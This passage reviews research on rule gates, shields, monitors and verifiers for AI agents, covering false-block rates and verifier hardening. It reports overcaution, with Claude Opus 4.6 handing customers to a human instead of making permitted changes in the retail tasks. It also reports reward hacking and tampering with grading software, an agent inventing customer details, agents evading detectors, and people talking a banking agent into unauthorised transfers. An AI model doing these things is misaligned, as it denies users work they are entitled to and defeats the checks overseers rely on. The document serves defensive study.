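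A safety result means little without the rate of wrongly blocked actions. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of attempts when the gate that checked transfers allowed almost any of them, and in none of 879 attempts under the strictest rules. But the strictest rules set the transfer limit at zero dollars, so the gate would have blocked every honest transfer too. The contest therefore doesn't show how much honest work a useful rule would block.

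### How small error rates add up

Suppose a gate wrongly blocks 1% of permitted steps, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that obeys every rule then has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, probability of completing a 50-step task without interruption. The gate therefore interrupts about 39% of compliant 50-step tasks and 87% of compliant 200-step tasks. To interrupt no more than 5% of the 50-step tasks, it could wrongly block only about 0.1% of permitted steps.

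A deterministic gate that wrongly blocks a permitted action will block it every time, so its mistakes are not independent. If it wrongly blocks 1% of steps, it makes an average of 0.5 mistakes per 50-step task. If each affected task contains ten mistakes, the gate interrupts only 5% of tasks. But retrying the same action doesn't help in those tasks, so the agent has to find another route or give up.

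Missed violations add up in the same way. If each step is a violation with probability q, and a judge independently misses a fraction β of violations, Ray gives the probability that at least one gets through in H steps as

1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ.

If 2% of steps are violations and the judge misses 10% of them, a 50-step task has a 9.5% chance of containing a violation that the gate allowed.

### The least possible rate of false blocks

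A designer can reduce missed violations by blocking more actions, but this usually means blocking more permitted ones too. Ray uses a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to show the best trade-off available to a gate that relies on a fallible judge. Suppose the judge rates each proposed action as high, medium or low risk, with these frequencies:

| Judge's rating | Share of violations | Share of permitted actions | Ratio |
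|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Medium | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| Low | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |

The ratio is the number of percentage points of violations the gate catches for each percentage point of permitted actions it blocks, so the best gate blocks the actions with the highest ratio first. Blocking only high-risk actions misses 40% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of permitted actions. If the gate also blocks medium-risk actions, it misses 10% of violations and wrongly blocks 20% of permitted actions. To miss only 5% of violations, it must also block a random half of low-risk actions, and it then wrongly blocks 60% of permitted actions.

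Each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of false blocks, and Ray calls the curve of these minimums a frontier. No voting scheme or other wrapper can do better than this frontier if it uses only the same information. A judge with new information, such as where a payee's details came from, may do better, though extra information doesn't always help.

Some points on the frontier require randomness, such as blocking a random half of the low-risk actions. A deterministic gate with only these three ratings can't achieve 5% misses, so it must either allow 10% or block everything. This limitation matters less when a judge gives finely graded scores.

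Ray measured the trade-off between missing violations and blocking permitted instructions for 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of which were attackers' goals. Ray used a sample of known violations to set each judge's threshold so that the expected miss rate stayed below a target. With a target of 10%, a judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted instructions.

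With a target miss rate of 5%, the method blocked everything for all 23 judges, apparently because the sample was small. It set each threshold using half of the 35 violations, and 17 or 18 examples are too few for it to certify a 5% miss rate, however good the judge is. A strict guarantee can therefore make a gate block legitimate work because the developer has too few examples of violations.

### What an agent does after a block

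The frontier describes a single decision whose circumstances the gate does not affect. In a longer task, a block may change what the agent does next. Ray gives an example of two systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges. When a gate blocks the first action, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Keeping the second system safe takes more intervention, but a developer can't tell from recordings of ungated runs which of the two they have. Ray proves that no method limited to such recordings and the judge's scores can determine the trade-off for every system.

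A developer therefore has to run the agent with the gate in place. Ray did this with a 7-billion-parameter agent on AgentDojo, using 949 runs for each condition. Ray tested two gates, one with a 3-billion-parameter judge and the other with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
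| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge nearly eliminated successful attacks, but the agent completed fewer tasks. The larger judge reduced task completion only slightly, and its effect on attacks may have been due to chance.

Ray also compared runs of the same 389 tasks with and without a gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking can lead an agent into an attack that would otherwise have failed, though ordinary variation between runs may explain some of these cases.

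The number of completed tasks fell less than the blocking rate would suggest. If the stricter gate had blocked 78% of calls at random, only about 1% of three-call tasks would have avoided a block. The agent still completed about 70% as many tasks as it did without a gate. Either many of the blocked calls were unnecessary, or the agent found other ways to finish.

### Airline gates that raised success

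Blocking can also help an agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The agent has a written policy and tools for changing bookings, but the tools carry out any well-formed request, including those the policy forbids. In 78% of the failures observed with a small model, the booking database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error. Wrongly cancelling a ticket fails the task, so a gate that blocks the cancellation gives the agent another chance to succeed.

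Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates, which block cancellations of tickets that don't qualify, baggage changes that break the allowance rules, any change to the number of passengers, and any change to a record that the agent has not read. Each gate compares the request with the database, without calling a model, and gives the agent a reason when it blocks a request. If a gate's code crashes, the request goes through. This avoids some false blocks, but the gates therefore don't provide the guaranteed check that Anderson demanded.

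The researchers ran 50 tasks five times each with GPT-4o mini, then repeated the comparison with 15 new random seeds per task. They also tested GPT-5.2 but did not replicate that result.

| Agent | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| GPT-4o mini, replication | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
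| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The gain for GPT-5.2 is less certain because its interval almost reaches zero. For GPT-4o mini in the first experiment, most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks on all five attempts, up from 8%.

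In one task, a customer lied to get a cancellation. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 solved it in all 16 attempts with the gates, and in at most one of 16 without them. The gate relied on the database, so the customer's lie did not affect its decision.

### The audit and the controls

Reddy and colleagues audited the four gates and a fifth candidate, which enforced a rule about basic economy tickets. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked change. Precision is the share of blocks that were correct. The last column gives the percentage-point change in success when they removed one gate from the set of five.

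| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Precision | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |

Only removing the cancellation gate lowered success. The baggage gate was as deterministic as the others, but 40 of its 42 blocks were wrong. The passenger gate never made a mistake, yet success was higher without it. Chance could explain a difference of that size, but a correct block can also leave an agent stuck. In one task, GPT-4o mini kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

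Two control experiments limit the claim. In the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the tools already refuse many forbidden requests, so gates mostly repeat existing checks. With gates, success fell from 40 to 37 of 64 runs. The difference could be chance, but a bug that made a gate block corrected requests largely accounted for it. On BFCL, a benchmark of function calls, a gate that checked whether the requested function existed blocked nothing in 200 tasks. Success was 52.5% without the gate and 51.0% with it.

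The gates raised success by 30 points on eight airline tasks chosen because they often involved the targeted violations, far more than on the full set. Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, and the replication changed the random seeds but not the tasks. They didn't test whether repeating the rules in the agent's instructions would work as well. Some of the benefit may have come from the explanations in the refusal messages, which the agent could use to fix its mistakes.

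### When enforcement lowered success

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, tested other enforcement systems on the airline and retail tasks. Two of them, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts (ABC), check fixed rules during a run. The table gives the share of tasks the agent completed, including those where it broke a rule.

| Tasks and agent | No enforcement | AgentSpec | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
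| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |
| Retail, GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 23.7% | 19.3% |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 44.7% | 35.1% |

With ABC, Claude Opus 4.6 completed about a third fewer retail tasks, while the share of its runs without a violation barely changed, from 87.7% to 88.6%. This fits Reddy and colleagues' control, since retail gates have fewer silent violations to prevent. But both systems slightly raised Gemini 3 Flash's retail score, so the drop in completed tasks isn't a general rule. Each score comes from one attempt per task, so small differences mean little.

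Claude Opus 4.6 was already too cautious on the retail tasks. Without enforcement, it transferred the customer to a human in 23 tasks that required it to make a change. In one, it looked up everything it needed for an exchange, then transferred the customer instead of making it. More refusals could easily make an agent this cautious worse.

Soteria, He and colleagues' own system, is meant to prevent this by giving the agent a permitted route. The agent first writes a plan, and Dafny tries to prove that every path through it obeys the rules. During the run, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, and the agent can consult the plan for another step. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.4% of retail tasks this way. When the researchers added the monitor to agents that already had plans, airline completion rose from 54% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and stayed at 62% for Gemini 3 Flash. Blocking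 therefore seems to reduce task completion less when the agent has a plan that shows what it may do instead. The researchers also report no rule violations with Soteria, but they scored violations with the same rules that the monitor enforced.

Soteria did less well on 43 tasks involving files, documents and a command line. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of these without enforcement and 18.6% with Soteria. The paper's main measure counts only tasks completed without breaking a rule, and by that measure success rose from 11.6% to 18.6%.

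### Legitimate methods that a rule excludes

Which of those two measures matters more depends on whether the rules are worth enforcing. Some rules in He et al. dictate how the agent works, such as requiring it to read every file back after writing it. An agent that writes a correct file without reading it back has broken the rule but done the task.

Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the steps in the plan. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, but the plan covers only the cancellation, strict mode blocks the harmless lookup. The ordinary mode allows it because no rule forbids it.

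It isn't always clear whether an unexpected method is legitimate. In one airline task, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave full credit, but He and colleagues count the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Whoever writes a fixed rule has to settle such questions in advance, often before anyone has thought of the method.

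Verifiers can reject good work in the same way, as Huang and colleagues found when the work used unfamiliar notation. Hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* deprived agents of a legitimate way to find their mistakes.

### Learning behind a shield

A gate that operates during training, which reinforcement learning researchers call a shield, also affects what the agent learns. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two common forms. A shield can remove unsafe actions from the list the agent chooses from or, if the agent chooses a number such as a steering angle, replace an unsafe value with a safe one. Training should then account for the action the agent carried out, not only the one it proposed.

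*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to build shields automatically from rules in temporal logic. In all the paper's experiments, agents with shields performed at least as well as agents without them, and in most cases they learned better.

A shield that blocks fatal moves can help an agent learn. Suppose an agent must cross a grid to a goal ten steps away, and at every step one of its four moves leads into lava and ends the attempt. An agent that moves at random survives ten steps only 5.6% of the time, so it rarely gets far enough to learn where the goal is. With the shield, every attempt can continue. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar advantage in a game where an opponent tries to catch the agent. The shield assumes the opponent will make the moves that are worst for the agent, so the agent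 can learn its task without first discovering how to avoid capture.

A shield can also keep an agent from finding good solutions. In another of that paper's environments, the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, and the shield keeps it a minimum distance from the lava, set by how much risk the designer accepts. If the best route runs closer than that, the agent never tries it, however long it trains.

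Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of shielding is that the designer needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns such a model from the agent's experience and by default updates the shield every 1,000 attempts. Safety then conflicts with exploration, because a cautious shield blocks actions it has little data on, which prevents it from collecting more. The paper therefore also examines whether it is worthwhile to let the agent explore without a shield for a period.

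A designer can forbid a coding agent from writing to the test files without an elaborate model, and an honest fix rarely requires changing those files. A shield that blocked every unfamiliar command would reduce capability more, because the agent could never learn which of those commands were useful. An agent trained behind a shield may also never learn to avoid the forbidden actions, so removing the shield after training could be risky.

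### Time and computation

Fixed rules add little delay. The Open Agent Passport checks each tool call against written rules. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops it, measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision. Applying the rules takes about 15 milliseconds, and the remaining time is used to look up the agent's permissions, sign a record of the decision and handle the web request. The 53-millisecond figure excludes the time the request spends travelling over the user's network. A version that ran on the user's machine took 174 milliseconds because it started a separate Python process for each check.

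Fifty checks at 53 milliseconds each take less than three seconds, while a single tool call often takes between 200 milliseconds and several seconds. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds for a similar control layer in a prototype for managing cloud computers. Such figures are scarce. Dantas and colleagues compared six enforcement systems, but overhead was reported for only one, and none of the studies in the review measured the effect on total task time.

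A check can save time. Soteria's monitor reduced GPT-5.4-mini's median time per step on the airline tasks from about 2.5 seconds to about one second, because the agent spent less time recovering from bad actions. But writing and verifying plans raised the average cost of an airline task from 3.1 to 12.5 cents for GPT-5.4-mini and from 32 to 80 cents for Claude Opus 4.6, since Soteria makes a new plan each time the customer replies. On the file and command-line tasks, which need only one plan, the cost for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97 to 43 cents.

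Checks that call a language model at every step add more computation. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models with an added planning stage and verifier, using the same model in every role. This multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8, depending on the model and task. Success rates changed little, and in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule.

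The most common violation was inventing customer details. In one run without the verifier, the customer hesitated to give any identification, so the agent tried "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. Sah and colleagues recommend a fixed rule that checks whether each identifier appeared earlier in the record. The rule needs no model, so it should use much less compute than their verifier.

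### The work of writing and maintaining rules

He and colleagues needed a few hours for each of their three sets of tasks, which had 24, 33 and 41 rules. A language model drafted the rules from the written policy, and the researchers checked them clause by clause. They still found wrong and missing rules when they later audited the results. A few hours is a modest amount of work for one airline's policy, but Dantas and colleagues conclude that the expert effort does not scale to all the settings where people use agents.

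Rules also need maintenance. People have to update the Open Agent Passport's rules by hand whenever a policy changes. Its first version judges each call separately, so an agent could exceed an overall limit by making many small transfers. A running total like the one in Ray's payments example would prevent this. Uchibeke plans something similar for the next version, but people also have to test each new rule.

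Testing for false blocks requires knowing which actions were right. Reddy and colleagues could calculate the baggage gate's 5% precision because the benchmark supplies a reference solution for each task. A company with real customers has no reference solutions, so someone has to review the blocks and decide which were mistakes. Correcting the rule may then be quick. If the baggage gate's 40 wrong blocks all come from misreading one clause in the policy, correcting that reading would remove them.

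## Whether a fixed check can last as agents grow stronger

Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops language models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that checks used in training need revision even when the policy behind them hasn't changed and no one has found a mistake in them. Stronger agents find ways to pass that weaker agents missed, so a check that worked well for one generation of models may fail with the next. If the team is right, even the most carefully built deterministic check will work only for a limited time.

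### The argument against fixed checks

The argument runs as follows:

1. Every check is a proxy for what people want, so there is a gap between passing it and doing the task.
2. Stronger optimisation finds more of that gap.
3. However much people improve the check, some gap always remains.
4. Therefore no fixed check stays reliable as agents grow stronger.

The Qwen team bases the claim about proxies on the fact that people find it hard to say what they want. A user may not realise that the date function should reject 29 February 2023 until they see it return nonsense. Training makes the omission matter more because it rewards any work that passes the check. The team concludes that developers must keep rebuilding their checks as the agents improve.

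The paper cites Rice's theorem and Skalse and colleagues' work on hackable rewards to support the claim that perfect checks are unattainable, but neither proves it. Despite Rice's theorem, a verifier can avoid accepting wrong programs by rejecting every program it can't prove correct. Skalse and colleagues show that hacking is nearly always possible, but not that training will lead to it.

### Where the check is the goal

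Some checks test the goal itself rather than a proxy for it. A person who wants a sudoku solved wants a grid that obeys the rules, and a program can check that completely. A program can also completely check a proof of a given statement, if the proof checker's kernel is sound. A gate can exactly enforce some payment rules, such as a daily cap of 100 per recipient, however capable the agent is.

These exceptions are narrow because people usually have a further purpose. A guarantee can therefore become less useful as agents grow more capable, even if it still holds. For example, the cap may exist to limit losses from fraud. An agent could pay 100 to each of several accounts, and the gate would still hold every recipient to the cap, but the cap would prevent less fraud.

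### Gaps that training finds and gaps that it does not

Optimisation can widen the gap between a check's reward and the true reward, but whether it does depends on the kind of gap. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a setting where a program can compute the true reward exactly. They used sets of rules that allow or block an agent's action according to ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. These features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a computer to list them all.

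The model had to explain a decision by naming the features responsible for it. A set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. An ideal explanation names a sufficient set with no unneeded features. The true score combines recall, which falls when an explanation leaves out a necessary feature, and precision, which falls when it names irrelevant ones.

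The researchers trained Qwen3 4B for 150 steps with the exact verifier and with several degraded ones, while the exact verifier scored every response in the background. The model's true score before this training was 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Verifier in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Works from rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
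| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Claude Haiku identifies the named features | 0.865 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Checks only that the named features are sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 |

The verifier in the last row never penalises extra features, so the model learned to name nearly every feature. If three features decide a case and the model names those three plus five others, this verifier gives a full score, but the exact score is 0.55. The verifier with a missing rule often misjudged how good an explanation was, but it usually ranked explanations in the right order. The training algorithm compares responses to the same task, so their order matters more than the scores themselves.

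The verifier that checked only the decision failed for a different reason. Nearly every response soon contained the right decision and earned the same reward, so in 137 of the 150 steps the algorithm had no difference in reward to learn from. The Qwen team calls this saturation and counts it as a second way a check can stop working. An accurate check can saturate too, but harder tasks are enough to restore the signal. Lean's kernel, for example, can check proofs of ever harder theorems without being changed.

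There is some evidence that more capable models exploit checks more. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with Phi-3.5-mini, training with the sufficiency verifier ended 0.017 below training with the exact one, which could be chance. After more preparatory training, the gap was 0.087. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Training affects whether a model uses the exploits that its capability lets it find.

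The sufficiency verifier did harm in all ten replication runs, though in three of them the loss was within the margin of error. The losses were much smaller than in the original experiment, at 0.02 to 0.10 compared with about 0.22, and the researchers could not explain why. They only trained models with up to about 4 billion parameters, and all the training results that showed harm came from one kind of task.

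So a gap in a check can be permanent without doing much damage. The missing rule did not measurably hurt the model, and the holes in Zhang's test suite did not grow in importance during training. To show that a check will fail, a critic has to identify wrong work that passes and that the agent is likely to produce, not just show that such work exists.

Arunkumar and colleagues offer a way to look for dangerous gaps before training. They wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each verifier ranked the worse of two above the better. The sufficiency verifier did so 21% of the time, and the one that confused related features did so 3% of the time. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored work too high did more damage than those that scored it too low, so they advise designers to err on the strict side. The test needs examples of known quality, which are expensive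 to collect for most tasks.

Even if no fixed check lasts, developers can still use one for a whole training run and replace it before the next. Each version can be deterministic, but scores from different versions are not comparable unless someone regrades the old work.

### When verifying is easier than solving

How often developers need a new version of a check depends partly on how hard it is to verify an agent's work. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that many tasks, such as Sudoku, are much easier to verify than to solve. Other tasks are harder to verify than to do. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet that can be proposed in a sentence takes years to test on a population.

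Preparation can make a task easier to verify. With an answer key, a grader can mark a competition problem at a glance, and with enough tests, a computer can check a program that would be tedious to read. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In the tasks best suited to training, everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and the verifier is fast, can check many solutions at once, tracks quality closely and can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

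The Qwen team claims that coding agents now produce complex software more easily than anyone can check it, reversing the usual pattern in which checking is easier. Its evidence includes 104 tasks in which a model had to write a complete codebase from a description, and other models picked the attempt they judged best out of up to four. The best evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with the original project's tests on 70.4% of tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 54.5%. One evaluator often read the code without running it and sometimes repaired a bug before grading it. More detailed instructions improved its accuracy at first, but the most detailed version lowered it from 67.4% to 59.6%.

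The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The Qwen team could measure its evaluators' mistakes only because people had already written tests for those projects, which is the kind of preparation Wei describes. Verifying becomes the harder part when nobody has done that work or when the request leaves most of the design open. Project size also matters. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, language models monitoring agents caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming puzzles but only 42% to 65% on tasks from large projects.

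Wei and the Qwen team disagree more directly about websites. Wei says that a layperson can quickly tell whether a site like Instagram works. That is true of what a visitor sees, but the Qwen team found that the reliability of a judgment depends on how the judge inspects the site. When judges worked from screenshots and source code, the model they were training learned to raise its score by writing longer code. This didn't happen with a judge that clicked through the page in a live browser. Even that judge, like Wei's layperson, would probably miss a security flaw that no visitor triggers.

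For reward hacking, though, it matters more whether finding wrong work that passes is easier than doing the task. A check can be easy to run and also easy to fool. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier met Wei's condition, since it closely tracked quality on ordinary answers, yet it accepted a lone brace. A sudoku check doesn't have this weakness because no wrong grid obeys all the rules.

### A monitor with a growing list of shortcuts

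The Qwen team applied its own advice to agents that repair bugs. The verifier ran tests on the finished code, which didn't show whether the agent had worked out the repair or copied it. The team first closed the leaks it knew about by removing later changes from each project's history and cutting off network access where a task didn't need it. After that, 41% of attempts that tampered with the grading software passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. Only 4.3% of attempts retrieved an existing solution, but 72% of those passed.

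To catch such attempts, the team added a monitor that records the agent's commands, network connections, version-control operations, file reads and edits, and final repair. The monitor compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns. Each entry specifies the evidence to look for, the kind of leak it suggests and how to respond. When an attempt matches a serious pattern, the training algorithm penalizes individual tokens, which lowers the reward for using the shortcut.

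The list stays fixed during each round of training. Between rounds, the team samples recent attempts, giving priority to those that passed the tests or set off the monitor. An AI reviewer searches them for new shortcuts, and those that recur go on the list for the next round. The table gives average results over three versions of SWE-bench. A success is "hacked" if it matches a pattern on the list and "clean" otherwise.

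| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean successes | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Hacked successes | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All successes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the agent worse. In the run without the monitor, the pass rate stayed high late in training while clean successes dropped sharply.

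The size of the improvement is uncertain because the monitor that shaped the agent's behavior was also used to measure it. The numbers would be the same whether the agent stopped cheating or switched to shortcuts missing from the monitor's list, much as Uesato and colleagues' simulated agent learned to evade its detector. The monitor can also count an honest repair as a hack because the agent opened a page on the list.

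A second, independent measurement would help separate these possibilities. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring each attempt once with the verifier used in training and again with a panel of verifiers the agent has never encountered. An agent that has learned only to satisfy its training verifier will score well with the first and badly with the panel. For the bug-repair agent, people could read a random sample of the clean successes and count the shortcuts the monitor missed.

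### Attacking a verifier in order to repair it

Developers can also search for exploits before an agent trains on a task. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automate this search. One language model, the hacker, gets up to three tries to earn full marks without doing the task. If it succeeds, a second model, the fixer, edits the verifier to reject the exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the edit stays only if the solver passes. The loop repeats until the hacker fails or ten rounds have passed.

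The hacker can read the verifier's code, which an agent in training normally can't. This advantage is meant to make up for using a weaker model. Gemini 3 Flash was both hacker and fixer. The researchers then tested the repaired verifiers with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model that could not read the code.

| Attempts that the verifier accepted | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits | 62% | 0% |
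| KernelBench, the attacker's own ideas | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest attempts | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, the attacker's own ideas | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest attempts | 76% | 65% |

KernelBench tests whether agents can write faster programs for graphics processors. All its tasks in the experiment share one verifier, so every repair helped on all of them. Terminal Bench has varied command-line tasks that need separate repairs. On one task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation. This stopped agents from faking the result, but it also rejected legitimate solutions that used a slightly different method.

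The 98% pass rate for honest attempts on KernelBench required an extra step. The researchers had used a single reference solution as the solver to save time. That solution didn't need a standard feature that most honest programs use, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking that feature. The loop's final verifier rejected all the attacks, but also all the honest work. The researchers then showed the fixer some of the rejected honest programs and had it relax the rules responsible, which restored the honest pass rate while still rejecting the attacks.

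Later work by some of the same researchers protects honest solutions better. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first move the verifier into a separate sandbox that receives only a specified list of the agent's files. The loop can then edit the verifier and shorten or extend the list. Each repair has to pass a review. The repaired verifier must also accept a collection of known honest solutions, and a model starting afresh must still be able to solve the task.

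GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, did the repairs for 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The table shows how often attempts by Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, succeeded.

| Verifier | Honest attempts | Attacks without help | Attacks with known exploits | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| In a separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
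| After up to 15 rounds of repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Isolation provided most of the protection against known exploits, many of which tamper with software that the grader relies on. It did little against an attacker that could read the code. Repairs lowered that attacker's success rate by 19 points in the first two rounds but by only 4 in the last five. Without the safeguards for honest work, the repair loop lowered the rate further, to 57.5%, but the success rate of honest work dropped to 71.2%.

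The results support the Qwen team's view that developers should keep revising their checks. They also show that a model can do this revising even if it is less capable than the agent, since a weaker model with better information made a stronger one's attacks fail more often. The finished verifier is still an ordinary program, although models repair it. The process cost an estimated $1.45 per task for Terminal Bench and $4.42 for KernelBench, low enough to repeat it for each new generation of agents.

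How well these verifiers would resist reward hacking during training is unknown. Zeng and colleagues gave each attacker three tries per task, whereas an agent in training may make thousands, and the training algorithm reinforces any that succeed. The researchers leave testing the verifiers in reinforcement learning to future work.

The loop can also repair only the flaws its hacker finds. Moya and colleagues saw a similar limit in simulations, where hacking remained common if audits covered only a small part of the accepted errors. As currently written, some tasks have no adequate verifier. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover it. From inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so a better test would need access to the underlying disk.

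### Letting an agent contest an impossible task

Repairing the verifier doesn't help when a task has no honest solution. If two tests require different outputs for the same date, an agent can pass only by cheating, and a fixed verifier rewards it for doing so. Such tasks are easy to mistake for hard ones. When the Qwen team grouped training tasks by how often a model solved them, the group it never solved contained far more faulty tasks than the others.

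One remedy is to let the agent report the fault instead of exploiting it. This option reduced cheating by some models in Zhong and colleagues' *ImpossibleBench*. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes a more structured version, in which the agent must explain what makes the problem difficult or unsolvable. The agent is told that a report does not count as failing the task.

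Rewarding reports during training could produce many false ones. A more elaborate, untested proposal treats each report as an appeal that must include evidence. A program could confirm that a file is missing or that two tests contradict each other. Harder cases would go to a model, then to a more capable model and finally to a person. If the appeal succeeded, the developer would discard the attempt and repair the task.

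The agent would also have to state the probability that its appeal will succeed, and the Brier rule would score that forecast. The rule charges the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose an appeal has a 30% chance. The average cost of saying 0.3 is

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21,

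and the average cost of saying 0.9 is

0.3 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.003 + 0.567 = 0.57.

If the true chance is c and the agent states r, the average penalty is (r − c)² + c(1 − c). The second term doesn't depend on r, so the agent minimizes its average penalty by stating the true chance. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a paper on training language models to state their confidence in their answers, calls scoring rules with this property "proper".

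A proper scoring rule makes forecasts honest, but it doesn't ensure that the agent appeals at the right times. An appeal with an honest forecast of 30% still incurs an average penalty of 0.21, while not appealing incurs none, so an agent might learn never to appeal. To prevent this, the developer could interrupt some attempts at random, ask the agent how likely an appeal would be to succeed, and penalise it if it gives a high probability but had not appealed. The developer could also set impossible tasks to catch agents that don't appeal, at least until they learned to recognise such tasks. Conversely, an agent could file hopeless appeals without penalty by giving them a probability of zero, so the developer would need a separate penalty for wasting the judge's time.

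*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) demonstrates on practical datasets that rewards for stated confidence can also be hacked. In an appeal, the agent forecasts the judge's ruling, which may differ from the truth. If the agent expects a false claim to convince the judge, it gets its best score by stating a high probability. If the appeal succeeds, it also avoids a task it could have done.
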